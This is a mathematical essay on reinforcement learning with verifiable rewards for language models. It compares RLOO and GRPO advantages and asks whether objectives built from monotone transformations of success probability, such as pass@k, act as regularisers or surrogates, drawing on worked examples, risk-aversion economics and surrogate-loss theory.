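# Regularisation or Surrogate Maximisation: How to Read a Training Objective That Is a Monotone Transformation of a Metric

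## The question and the training method it comes from

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model attempts a problem several times, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training adjusts the model to make the right attempts more likely.

Every such procedure tries to increase some quantity, its objective. Some objectives can be written in two equivalent ways, either as the chance of a correct answer plus an extra term or as a single function that rises with some other measure of success. In the first form, the extra term looks like a *regulariser*, which is roughly an addition meant to keep a model from fitting its training problems too closely. In the second, the whole objective is a *surrogate*, a function that one maximises in place of the metric one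 cares about, expecting the metric to rise with it. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2026) noticed that one of their objectives fits both descriptions exactly, and asked which one to use, in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, first circulated in October 2025.

### Training on problems that a program can check

The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of language models. Training from human feedback had relied on a reward model, a second network that learns to predict which answers people prefer. *Tulu 3* replaced this network with a checking function that gives a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The training set held about 30,000 prompts: roughly 7,500 school word problems, 7,500 harder mathematics problems, and 15,000 instructions with a constraint that a program can test. For the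 mathematics, the checker extracts the model's final answer and compares it with the reference answer. The size of the reward only sets a scale, and most work uses the 0/1 reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives an idea of the quantities involved. Each training step took 32 questions and sampled 16 answers to each, 512 answers in all, and the run lasted 10,400 steps. Fixed rules checked final answers in mathematics, and test cases checked code. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, the model's average accuracy on a single attempt went from 15.6% to 77.9%, with no human-written solutions to imitate. (The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning inside the right tags, which the mathematical treatments ignore.)

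Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, reduce the many published algorithms to one loop. The engineer samples some prompts, the model generates answers, something outside the model labels them good or bad, and the engineer fine-tunes the model on the result. They warn that if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer, there is nothing to fine-tune on, and improving the fine-tuning step will not help.

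### Success probability and pass@k

A language model samples its answer from a probability distribution, so it can answer the same prompt correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. The *success probability* ρ of a prompt is the probability that a sampled answer is correct. Since the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, ρ is also the expected reward.

Success probabilities differ enormously from prompt to prompt. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, print three programming problems on which Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, had success probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. A single attempt at the last of these is nearly hopeless. A hundred attempts are not, and this is the idea behind *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k independent answers is correct. All k attempts fail with probability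 (1 − ρ)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − ρ)^k.

Pass@1 equals ρ. For the problem with ρ = 0.005, pass@100 is about 0.39. Chen and colleagues found that Codex solved 28.8% of the 164 problems in their benchmark with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

We cannot observe ρ directly, so we have to estimate pass@k. Chen and colleagues drew 200 answers per problem, counted the correct ones, and computed the chance that k answers picked from those 200 without replacement would include at least one correct answer. They show that simply putting the observed success rate into the formula above gives a biased estimate.

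For a set of prompts, *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) applies the formula to each prompt and then averages the results. The order of these steps affects the result. A model with ρ = 0.5 on each of two prompts has an average pass@1 of 0.5 and an average pass@2 of 0.75. A model with ρ = 0.9 on one prompt and 0.1 on the other has the same average pass@1 but an average pass@2 of 0.59.

### From marks to updates: RLOO and GRPO

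The marks still have to turn into a change in the model. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x; in reinforcement learning this distribution goes by the name of *policy*. The success probability is the sum of π(y | x) over all correct answers y. Training needs the gradient of ρ, written ∇ρ, which is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises ρ fastest. The gradient of a probability equals that probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and so

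∇ρ = average over sampled answers y of r(y) · ∇ log π(y | x),

where r(y) is the 0/1 reward. This is the *policy gradient*, which Ronald Williams turned into a training algorithm called REINFORCE in 1992. Its use is that the right-hand side is an average over the model's own answers, so one can estimate it by sampling some. The factor ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction that makes answer y more likely. Ordinary supervised training would take the same direction if somebody had supplied y as the model answer, and Davis and Recht accordingly describe most reinforcement learning on language models as supervised learning on outputs that the model itself produced.

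With raw 0/1 rewards the estimate is noisy, and wrong answers contribute nothing to it. The usual repair is to subtract a *baseline* from each reward. The average of ∇ log π(y | x) over the model's own answers is zero, so subtracting a number that does not depend on the answer in question leaves the expected update where it was, and a well-chosen number removes much of the noise. What remains after the subtraction, sometimes with further scaling, is the *advantage* of an answer: the score that decides how hard the update pushes on it, and which way. With N sampled answers and advantages A₁, …, A_N, the model moves in the direction

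(1/N) · Σ Aᵢ · ∇ log π(yᵢ | x).

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. Much of the difference between training rules lies in how they compute the advantage Aᵢ.

RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, compares each answer with the others in its group:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (average reward of the other N − 1 answers).

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) used the estimator, which it credits to Kool and colleagues (2019), to train language models on human preferences. It found that the estimator beat PPO, the more complicated algorithm that was standard at the time. It argued that a pretrained model starts out so good that elaborate machinery for stabilising the updates adds little.

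GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, is the rule that DeepSeek used for R1. It subtracts the average of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of all N rewards) / (standard deviation of all N rewards).

The formulas differ in their baseline and in whether they divide by the standard deviation, and only the second difference matters much. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes the leave-one-out baseline as "slightly cleaner, not different in kind". *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), a textbook, shows that leaving one answer out gives the same update as subtracting the whole group's average, apart from a constant factor of N/(N − 1), which the step size can absorb. The step size can't absorb the division by the standard deviation in the same way, because the standard deviation changes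 from prompt to prompt. With eight answers per prompt, the advantages are as follows.

| Correct answers out of 8 | RLOO: each correct / each wrong answer | GRPO: each correct / each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 / −0.14 | 2.65 / −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.86 / −0.29 | 1.73 / −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.57 / −0.57 | 1.00 / −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.14 / −1.00 | 0.38 / −2.65 |

On a prompt that the model gets right half the time, GRPO's advantages are 1.75 times RLOO's. With one correct answer out of eight, or seven, they are 2.65 times as large. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), another textbook, lists this among the biases of GRPO: questions that the model gets nearly all right or nearly all wrong have a small standard deviation and therefore large advantages. (When all eight answers get the same mark, every advantage is zero under either rule, and the prompt teaches the model nothing on that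 step.)

The choice of advantage therefore determines how much each prompt counts, and so what the training maximises. With many samples per prompt, RLOO maximises ρ itself, while GRPO maximises 2 arcsin √ρ, which increases nonlinearly with ρ. In practice, GRPO also limits how far one batch of answers can move the model and often adds a small penalty for drifting from a reference model, but this formula omits both. The distinction is still relevant because *What Broke & Why*, from November 2026, advises readers to start with plain GRPO and try variants only when something specific goes wrong.

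### The dispute in its smallest form

Suppose now that somebody trains for pass@2. A line of algebra gives

pass@2 = 1 − (1 − ρ)² = 2ρ − ρ² = ρ + ρ(1 − ρ).

The expressions 2ρ − ρ² and ρ + ρ(1 − ρ) are the same function, so an optimiser takes the same steps whichever one it maximises. At ρ = 0.3, for example, the first is 0.60 − 0.09 = 0.51 and the second is 0.30 + 0.21 = 0.51.

The expressions 2ρ − ρ² and ρ + ρ(1 − ρ) are equal, but they look different to a reader. Someone who knows where 2ρ − ρ² comes from sees a metric in its own right, the chance that at least one of two attempts is correct, whereas ρ + ρ(1 − ρ) looks like accuracy plus a bonus. The bonus, ρ(1 − ρ), is the variance of the 0/1 reward. It is zero when the model always fails or always succeeds, and it peaks at 0.25 when ρ = 1/2. Maximising the bonus alone would keep the model right half the time, so it resembles the terms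 people add to an objective when they worry that a model is becoming overconfident.

Under pass@2, however, ρ(1 − ρ) is also the probability that the first attempt fails and the second succeeds. Adding this bonus to ρ gives pass@2, which keeps rising until ρ = 1. As ρ goes from 0.5 to 0.9, the bonus shrinks from 0.25 to 0.09, but pass@2 climbs from 0.75 to 0.99.

Thrampoulidis and colleagues raised the question about an objective that comes from a GRPO-style rule for pass@2. It has the same form, with arcsin √ρ in place of ρ and the standard deviation of the reward in place of its variance. In their account, the right description depends on which metric one is trying to raise. If the target is the 0/1 reward, GRPO was already maximising a suitable curve, and the new rule adds a regulariser to it. If the target is pass@k, the whole expression is a surrogate for pass@k, with no separate regulariser.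 They compare this case to training a classifier by minimising cross-entropy, a smooth stand-in for the number of errors.

They call both interpretations "mathematically consistent", but they think the surrogate description is more appropriate for methods built to raise pass@k, because pass@k is then the performance metric and ρ is only an intermediate quantity in computing it. This preference does not obviously apply to someone who set out to improve single answers and arrived at the same curve by giving easy prompts less weight.

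The gradient is the same under either description, but the wording matters because people use it to explain what training encourages. Thrampoulidis and colleagues, who describe the extra term as regularisation, write that it encourages the model to keep some probability on wrong answers, and so to explore other routes to a solution that may carry over to new problems. On the surrogate reading, more of the training effort goes to prompts the model rarely solves, because a second correct answer to a prompt adds nothing to pass@2 and improving on a prompt the model already solves therefore helps little. Someone who believes the regularisation account might give the extra term an adjustable strength and turn it up, while someone who thinks in terms of the surrogate would more naturally ask how many attempts the model will get in use and set k to match.

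Unlike the choice of words, the choice of target changes the trained model. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) cites an experimental finding by Yue and colleagues that, as k grows, the original model's pass@k eventually overtakes that of the model trained with verifiable rewards. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives the natural argument for training directly for pass@k, which is that a system that makes k attempts and checks them should be trained for k attempts. It also reports that such training can lower pass@1, citing results by Walder and Karkhanis on code generation. Which metric should be the target depends on who will use the answers. A programmer with unit tests can run a hundred candidates and keep one that passes. But as Chen and colleagues pointed out in 2021, an autocomplete tool has no tests to run, and its user wants to see a single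 completion.

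## What a monotone transformation preserves and when it gives a surrogate

On any one prompt, a model that improves by one of success probability ρ, pass@k or GRPO's 2 arcsin √ρ improves by all three. With several prompts, improving the average of one measure does not guarantee improving the average of the others. Whether an increasing function changes the goal depends on whether it is applied to the marks, to the overall average, or to each prompt's success probability before averaging.

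### Where the function enters

Take the marks first. Suppose somebody replaces the 0/1 reward r by g(r), where g is any increasing function. Since r has only two values,

g(r) = g(0) + (g(1) − g(0)) · r.

Any two points lie on a straight line, so g is effectively linear here, and its average over sampled answers is a constant plus a positive multiple of ρ. The constant has no effect on the expected gradient. The multiple changes the length of the step under RLOO but cancels under GRPO, which divides by a standard deviation scaled by the same factor. The reward of 10 in *Tulu 3* is harmless in this way as long as nothing else in the objective has its own scale.

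The usual thing with its own scale is the *KL penalty*, a penalty of strength β for moving the model's distribution over answers away from that of a reference model (normally the model as it was before this training). Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, start from the known form of the best model under such a penalty. It multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, and adding a constant to every reward changes nothing. For the 0/1 reward, *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025) derives the resulting success probability,

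aQ / (1 − Q + aQ), with a = e^(1/β),

where Q is the reference model's success probability. Training thus multiplies the odds of success by a. With Q = 0.1 and β = 1 the optimum is 0.23. If the reward is 10 and β stays at 1, the optimum is 0.9996, exactly as if one had kept the reward at 1 and cut β to 0.1.

This holds only for rewards with two values. When a reward can take more than two values, applying a curved function to it changes the goal, and the result differs from applying the same function to the expected reward. For this reason, *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies agents with several objectives, argues that maximising the expected value of a fairness function can't guarantee fairness, and that the function has to be applied to the expected returns instead.

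Applying an increasing function G to the overall average J keeps all models in the same order, whichever kind of average over prompts J is. The gradient of G(J) is G'(J)·∇J, which points in the same direction as ∇J. For example, the geometric mean of the success probabilities is the exponential of their mean logarithm, so both rank models in the same order. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses this property to convert measures of group welfare back into the units of individual outcomes, and calls the new versions "ordinally equivalent" to the old.

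What remains is to apply the function prompt by prompt and average afterwards:

J_F = average over prompts of F(ρ).

Davis and Recht, and Thrampoulidis and colleagues, both write their objectives in this form, and the dispute over regularisers and surrogates concerns only this form. The gradient is the average of F'(ρ)·∇ρ. When F is curved, the factor F'(ρ), the *gradient weight*, varies from prompt to prompt, which changes the direction of the step as well as its length.

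A training procedure can apply a transformation F that nobody chose. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (Okonkwo, Nomand et al., 2026) shows that drawing some prompts more often than others, according to their success probabilities, has the same expected effect as changing F. If the sampling favours prompts near a chosen success probability, with a bell-shaped falloff on the scale of arcsin √ρ, GRPO approximately maximises a smoothed count of the prompts whose success probability is above the chosen one.

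### Two models that change places

Suppose model A answers one prompt correctly with probability 0.9 and a second with probability 0.1. Model B answers each correctly with probability 0.4.

| Function averaged over the two prompts | Model A | Model B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ (accuracy) | 0.50 | 0.40 | A |
| arcsin √ρ (GRPO, up to a factor of 2) | 0.785 | 0.685 | A |
| √ρ | 0.632 | 0.632 | equal |
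| pass@2 | 0.59 | 0.64 | B |
| log ρ | −1.20 | −0.92 | B |

The functions in the table are all increasing, but they can rank the models differently because A is better on the first prompt and B is better on the second. If one model had been at least as good on both prompts, every increasing function would have scored it at least as high as the other.

The tie in the middle row is exact and marks the point where the ranking of the two models changes. Thrampoulidis and colleagues mention the family F(ρ) = ρ^q / q as a possible source of new training rules. At q = 1 this is accuracy, and as q falls towards 0 it behaves increasingly like the logarithm. Model A scores higher for every q above ½, and model B scores higher for every q below it.

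Averaging an increasing function F(ρ) over prompts orders all models exactly as mean accuracy does, ties included, only if F is a straight line. On two prompts, a model with success probabilities a and b has the same mean accuracy as a model with (a + b)/2 on both. If the orderings match, the two models must also tie on average F, so (F(a) + F(b))/2 = F((a + b)/2) for every a and b. An increasing function with this property is a straight line.

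The same difficulty affects any F that stands in for a metric, including the disputed objective, arcsin √ρ + √(ρ(1 − ρ)). This objective agrees with pass@2 in ranking model B (1.175) above model A (1.085). But suppose model C solves one prompt half the time and never solves the other, while model D solves each with probability 0.2. C has the higher mean accuracy (0.25 to 0.20) and the higher mean pass@2 (0.375 to 0.36), but D scores higher on GRPO's arcsin √ρ (0.464 to 0.393) and much higher on the disputed objective (0.864 to 0.643). GRPO's function can therefore reverse the ranking by accuracy, and the disputed objective can reverse the ranking by pass@2, so neither can be called a surrogate on the ground that it ranks models as the metric does.

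### The penalty inside a plain metric

For pass@2, one can say exactly what A loses by being uneven. Let μ be the mean of ρ over the prompts and Var(ρ) its variance across them. Pass@2 on one prompt is 1 − (1 − ρ)². The mean of a square equals the square of the mean plus the variance, so

mean pass@2 = 1 − (1 − μ)² − Var(ρ).

The first part, 1 − (1 − μ)², is the pass@2 of a model with accuracy μ on every prompt. For A it is 0.75. A's success probabilities lie 0.4 above and below their mean, so their variance is 0.16, and subtracting it gives a pass@2 of 0.59. B's variance is zero, so its pass@2 is equal to the first part, 0.64.

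The definition of pass@2 does not mention differences between prompts, yet its average over prompts contains a penalty on them. Expanding any curved metric around the mean produces such a term, so we should be cautious about inferring that an objective is a metric plus a regulariser because it contains a penalty.

The identity is also related to the bonus in the smallest form of the dispute, where pass@2 was ρ plus the reward variance ρ(1 − ρ). Averaged over prompts, that bonus equals μ(1 − μ) − Var(ρ). At a given mean accuracy, a larger average bonus for uncertain answers is therefore equivalent to a smaller variance in accuracy between prompts. The average bonus is 0.09 for model A and 0.24 for model B. We can read pass@2 as favouring an unsure model or as favouring similar accuracy across prompts, and no measurement of the objective can distinguish these readings.

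The sign of the variance term depends on the metric. Okonkwo and colleagues treat the probability that all k attempts succeed, written pass^k, as the mirror image of pass@k. It suits a user who needs a model to be right every time. With two attempts, pass^k is ρ² and its mean is μ² + Var(ρ), so uneven success now raises the score. A scores 0.41 and B scores 0.16.

For a general smooth F, the first terms of a Taylor expansion around μ give

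mean F(ρ) ≈ F(μ) + ½ F''(μ) · Var(ρ).

The term with the first derivative drops out because deviations from a mean average to zero. A function that bends downwards (negative F'') penalises spread, and one that bends upwards rewards it. The formula is exact for quadratics such as pass@2 and a good approximation for other functions when the spread is small. It is rough when the spread is as wide as A's. For the logarithm, it gives −1.01, but the true value is −1.20.

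GRPO is a mixed case because the second derivative of 2 arcsin √ρ is negative below ρ = ½ and positive above it. Its objective therefore discourages spread in ρ among hard prompts and encourages it among easy ones. Model A's values of ρ are symmetric about ½, so the two effects cancel and its average of 0.785 equals arcsin √0.5. The objective therefore does not penalise A's spread, even though A fails nine times out of ten on its second prompt.

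### The same functions in economics

The objective J_F has the same form as expected utility in economics, where a person facing a gamble applies a utility function u to each possible outcome, averages over the outcomes, and picks the gamble with the highest average. In J_F, prompts replace outcomes and F replaces u. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) presents a "score-of-utility view" of GRPO, with 2 arcsin √ρ as the utility. It shows that GRPO's advantage, with many samples, is the slope of this function times (r − ρ).

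Two utility functions lead to the same choices among all gambles only if one is an increasing straight-line function of the other, for the reason shown by the ties above. The standard measure of how much the curvature matters comes from a 1964 paper by John Pratt, reprinted in a later collection as Pratt (1992), *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*. Pratt's *risk premium* is the amount of expected money a person would give up to avoid a risk. For small risks, the premium is about half the variance times −u''/u', as worked out in *Paper Note: Risk aversion in the small and in the large* (2024), a summary of the argument. The division by u' is needed because multiplying u by ten also multiplies u'' by ten but changes no choices, so the size of u'' alone does not measure behaviour.

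For prompts, the premium is the mean accuracy that one would trade away for equal success everywhere. At ρ = ½, pass@2 and the logarithm are equally averse to small spreads because −F''/F' is 2 for both, even though their second derivatives are −2 and −4. For pass@k in general, −F''/F' is (k − 1)/(1 − ρ), which grows with k. By a theorem in Crawford (1991), *Arrow-Pratt Characterization of Comparative Risk Aversion*, a larger k is therefore more averse to uneven success at every level, not just for small spreads. GRPO's function and plain accuracy can't be ordered this way, since −F''/F' for GRPO's function changes sign at ½.

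In the economics of inequality, people take the place of outcomes. Atkinson (1970), in *On the measurement of inequality*, asked what income, if everybody had it, would produce the same social welfare as the actual distribution. The gap between this *equally distributed equivalent* and the mean income measures inequality. *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) notes that the measure is set by a single parameter, a judge's relative aversion to inequality, which is much like aversion to risk. The corresponding number for a language model is the success probability that, if it held on every prompt, would give the same average F as the model's actual success probabilities. It is found by applying the inverse of F to the average, which can't change any ranking because it happens after the averaging.

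| Objective | Model A: equal-success equivalent | Model B: equal-success equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| GRPO's arcsine | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Pass@2 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Logarithm | 0.30 | 0.40 |

These are easier to compare than the raw averages because they are all in units of success probability. Someone who cares about pass@2 should be indifferent between A and a model that succeeds 36% of the time on everything. The welfare functions in *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* cover the same range as a parameter α increases, from the plain mean (α = 0) through the geometric mean (α = 1) to the worst-off participant's outcome alone (α → ∞). They are the family ρ^q / q again, with q = 1 − α.

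A still closer parallel appears in *Leave No One Undermined* (2025), on choosing policies when their effects differ across a population. Its loss is the mean of regret raised to a power α, where regret is how far a group's outcome falls short of the best available. Following Atkinson, the paper rewrites this loss as

(mean regret × (1 + penalty for unequal regret))^α.

If we replace regret with the failure probability 1 − ρ, and α with k, the loss becomes the mean probability that all k attempts fail, which is one minus mean pass@k. For model A and k = 2, the mean failure probability is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.28, so the loss is (0.5 × 1.28)² ≈ 0.41, which is one minus the mean pass@2 of 0.59.

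Economists, too, have a function that can naturally be read either as a single objective or as a mean with a penalty, and *Leave No One Undermined* uses both readings. Its α is entirely a value judgement, whereas the exponent k in pass@k can be a fact about use, the number of attempts someone will make. In that case, the aversion to uneven success follows from wanting at least one correct answer per prompt and requires no view about fairness between prompts. If no one will make k attempts, k only sets how heavily the objective favours weak prompts.

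### What a surrogate loss guarantees

Statistics has a worked-out theory of when optimising one function is a sound way to pursue another. Thrampoulidis and colleagues appeal to it when comparing their objective to cross-entropy, and Davis and Recht do so when comparing GRPO and REINFORCE to two ways of training a classifier.

*Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) is the central treatment. A classifier gives each input x a score f(x), and the sign of the score is its prediction of a label y, which is +1 or −1. The aim is to make few errors, but the number of errors is a bad function to minimise because it stays constant until a score changes sign, then jumps. Practitioners therefore minimise the average of a smoother loss φ(y·f(x)), where y·f(x), the *margin*, is positive when the prediction is right. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), gives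 the support vector machine. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), gives logistic regression and is the two-class version of cross-entropy.

Consider a single input whose label is +1 with probability η. Bartlett and colleagues call φ *classification-calibrated* if, whenever η differs from ½, the lowest expected loss among scores of the wrong sign is strictly higher than the lowest among all scores. They prove that this condition on individual inputs is equivalent to a guarantee about whole classifiers: for any distribution of the data, if the average surrogate loss approaches its minimum, so does the error rate.

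The strength of the guarantee depends on the loss. A classifier whose hinge loss is within 0.1 of the minimum has an error rate within 0.1 of the best possible. For the exponential loss, which AdaBoost uses, the same 0.1 gap guarantees only that the error rate is within 0.44 of the best possible.

A convex loss φ is calibrated exactly when it has a negative derivative at zero. The hinge loss has slope −1 there and the logistic loss has slope −½, so both are calibrated, even though the hinge loss is zero for every margin above 1 and the logistic loss keeps decreasing slightly as the margin grows.

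Being monotone is not enough to make a loss a valid surrogate. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss equal to e^(−2·margin) for margins up to zero and e^(−margin) beyond. It is strictly decreasing and strictly convex, but it has a kink at zero. When η, the probability of the label +1, is 0.4, the score that minimises the expected loss is zero, which favours neither class even though −1 is the more probable label.

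For functions of ρ, the one-prompt condition holds automatically, because on a single prompt every strictly increasing F peaks at ρ = 1, where accuracy and pass@k also peak. There is usually also a rate, meaning a bound on how far the metric is from its maximum given how far the objective is from its own. For example, by the variance identity, 1 − μ is at most the square root of one minus mean pass@2, so a mean pass@2 of 0.99 ensures a mean accuracy of at least 0.90. The guarantee is weak far from the optimum. A mean pass@2 of 0.64 ensures a mean accuracy of only 0.40, and model B shows that no better bound holds in general.

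This justifies the word "surrogate" in the sense used in classification, but the comparison is weaker on why a surrogate is needed. Classifiers need one because the error count gives no gradient to follow. Language models don't have that problem, because sampling makes both ρ and pass@k vary smoothly with the model's parameters, and RLOO follows the gradient of ρ directly. The reason for choosing arcsin √ρ over ρ must therefore be something else, such as steadier updates or a different spread of effort across prompts.

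Bartlett and colleagues also say that minimising a suitable surrogate on a sample of data, besides making the computation feasible, "has a regularizing effect". For some very rich classes of classifier, one can bound the error of the classifier that minimises the surrogate, while no such bound exists for the one that minimises the error count itself. In classification, then, a function can be a surrogate and regularise at the same time, so showing that an objective fits one description doesn't rule out the other. This regularising effect is on generalisation from a finite sample, though, and calibration alone doesn't produce it.

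The central guarantee assumes that f can be any function. Real classifiers come from a restricted class, and the bound then includes an *approximation error*, which is the gap between the lowest surrogate loss in the class and the lowest possible over all functions. More data does not reduce this gap. Within such a class, the classifier with the lowest surrogate loss can make more errors than another. For example, suppose the class contains only two classifiers, and both are tested on the same three examples. The first has margins 0.5, 0.5 and −4, so it makes one error. The second has margins 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, so it makes two. The average hinge loss is 2.0 for the first and 1.17 for the second, so minimising it selects the classifier with more errors, as does minimising the logistic loss.

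### Does the choice matter at the optimum?

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any transformation to ρ itself. They argue that the choice is "superfluous" if the model is expressive enough and training finds the global maximum, because the best model under any increasing F puts all its probability on correct answers to every question. They liken this to the hinge and logistic losses, which lead to the same dividing line when some line separates the two classes perfectly. They add that the transformation may affect how optimisation proceeds, that its effects are hard to guess when there are several questions, and that the best choice will depend on the task.

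The argument is valid, but the premise that training reaches the maximum is probably weaker than the premise that the model is expressive enough. A model with billions of parameters could very likely memorise the answers to 30,000 training problems. However, Davis and Recht themselves warn about questions that nobody can answer. Okonkwo and colleagues report that about half the groups in a uniformly drawn batch are entirely right or entirely wrong, and GRPO learns nothing from the entirely wrong ones. Training also stops after a fixed budget, which was 300 updates in their experiments.

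The argument also implies that choosing between pass@1 and pass@100 as targets is superfluous, since they share the optimum ρ = 1. People who use the argument may not want to accept this. Anyone who thinks the number of attempts should influence training has already given up the assumption that training ends at the shared optimum.

If no attainable model solves every prompt, the objectives have different optima. Suppose that two prompts compete for the same parameters and that raising ρ₁ by 0.01 lowers ρ₂ by 0.02, so that the attainable models are those with 2ρ₁ + ρ₂ ≤ 1. A different model then maximises each objective.

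| Objective maximised | ρ₁ | ρ₂ | Mean accuracy | Mean pass@2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GRPO's arcsine | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Pass@2 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Logarithm | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.594 |

Maximising either accuracy or GRPO's objective means giving up the first prompt entirely, while maximising pass@2 keeps some success on both prompts. If a model could reach ρ = 1 on both prompts, all four rows would be identical. The constraint is artificial, but a similar conflict can arise within a single update. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* constructs a two-prompt case in which one gradient step on pass@10 raises pass@10 but lowers accuracy.

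In such a setting, choosing F(ρ) = ρ is no more neutral than choosing one of the alternatives. It gives equal weight to a rise from 0.0 to 0.1 and a rise from 0.9 to 1.0, which is right only if the user will take one answer to each question rather than two.

A KL penalty gives a metric and its monotone transformation different optima even when the model can represent any distribution and training finds the true maximum, because the penalty keeps the best success probability below 1. For example, when β = 0.5 and the reference model succeeds with probability 0.5 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, the penalised optimum for accuracy has success probabilities of 0.88 and 0.45. For pass@2, the equation that Matrenok and colleagues derive gives about 0.74 and 0.48. The best model for pass@2 therefore succeeds less often on the easier prompt than the best model for accuracy, and slightly more often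 on the harder one.

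## How to find the objective that an update rule maximises

The function 2 arcsin √ρ follows by a short calculation from the advantage that DeepSeek's researchers chose for GRPO, though it doesn't appear in GRPO's definition. The same calculation works for any rule in which an answer's advantage depends only on its mark and on the success rate for its prompt.

### From advantages to a function of ρ

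Take a single prompt in the population limit, where there are so many sampled answers that the observed success rate equals ρ. Every correct answer then has the same advantage, A₊, and every wrong answer has the same advantage, A₋, which is usually negative. Correct answers make up a fraction ρ of the sample, so the update is

ω₊ · (average of ∇ log π over correct answers) − ω₋ · (average of ∇ log π over wrong answers),

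with ω₊ = ρA₊ and ω₋ = −(1 − ρ)A₋.

Thrampoulidis and colleagues obtain both averages from the policy gradient. Over all answers, r · ∇ log π averages to ∇ρ. Wrong answers contribute nothing to this and correct answers are a fraction ρ of the total, so ∇ log π averages to ∇ρ/ρ over the correct answers alone. Over all answers, ∇ log π averages to zero, so the wrong answers have to cancel the correct ones, and their average is −∇ρ/(1 − ρ). Substituting both gives

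update = [ω₊/ρ + ω₋/(1 − ρ)] · ∇ρ.

By the chain rule, the gradient of F(ρ) is F'(ρ) · ∇ρ. The update is therefore a step of gradient ascent on the function F that satisfies

F'(ρ) = ω₊/ρ + ω₋/(1 − ρ).

Such an F always exists, because the right-hand side depends only on ρ and we can integrate it. Substituting the advantages back in simplifies the formula to F'(ρ) = A₊ − A₋, so the gradient weight of a prompt is the advantage of a correct answer minus that of a wrong one.

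Under RLOO with many samples, the advantages are 1 − ρ and −ρ, the gap is 1, and F(ρ) = ρ. GRPO divides both advantages by √(ρ(1 − ρ)), so the gap becomes 1/√(ρ(1 − ρ)), which is the derivative of F(ρ) = 2 arcsin √ρ. Davis and Recht mention a variant that divides by the variance instead of the standard deviation. Its gap is 1/(ρ(1 − ρ)), and F is the log-odds of success, log(ρ/(1 − ρ)). Dividing by the mean reward gives F(ρ) = log ρ.

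| r − ρ divided by | F(ρ) | Gradient weight at ρ = 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (RLOO) | ρ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| standard deviation (GRPO) | 2 arcsin √ρ | 10.1 | 3.3 | 2 | 3.3 | 10.1 |
| variance | log(ρ/(1 − ρ)) | 101 | 11.1 | 4 | 11.1 | 101 |
| mean | log ρ | 100 | 10 | 2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

F depends only on the gap between the advantages of correct and wrong answers, so it doesn't matter how much of that gap comes from encouraging correct answers and how much from discouraging wrong ones. Raw REINFORCE gives correct answers an advantage of 1 and wrong answers 0, and it has the same F as RLOO. Walder and Karkhanis's estimator for pass@k gives even wrong answers a positive advantage. With many samples, a correct answer gets 1 and a wrong one gets 1 − (1 − ρ)^(k−1). The gap is (1 − ρ)^(k−1), which is the derivative of pass@k divided by k. The rule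 therefore maximises pass@k even though it pushes up the wrong answers it samples, because it pushes up the correct ones more.

### From a function back to a rule

The calculation also runs in reverse. Choose a differentiable F, write ρ̂ for the observed success rate on a prompt, and give each answer the advantage

F'(ρ̂) · (r − ρ̂).

This equals GRPO's advantage multiplied by F'(ρ̂) · √(ρ̂(1 − ρ̂)), so Thrampoulidis and colleagues call it "essentially a one-line change" to existing GRPO code. If two of eight answers are correct, GRPO's advantages are 1.73 for the correct answers and −0.58 for the incorrect ones. The recipe gives 1.13 and −0.38 for pass@2, whose derivative at 0.25 is 1.5, and 3 and −1 for log ρ.

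The recipe estimates both F'(ρ) and ∇ρ from the same answers, and the product of two such estimates is generally biased. The rule therefore maximises the chosen F only in the population limit. A biased rule and an unbiased rule can share the same F, as two published rules for pass@k do, and in that case we cannot tell from F which will train better on a small sample.

### Where the result stops holding

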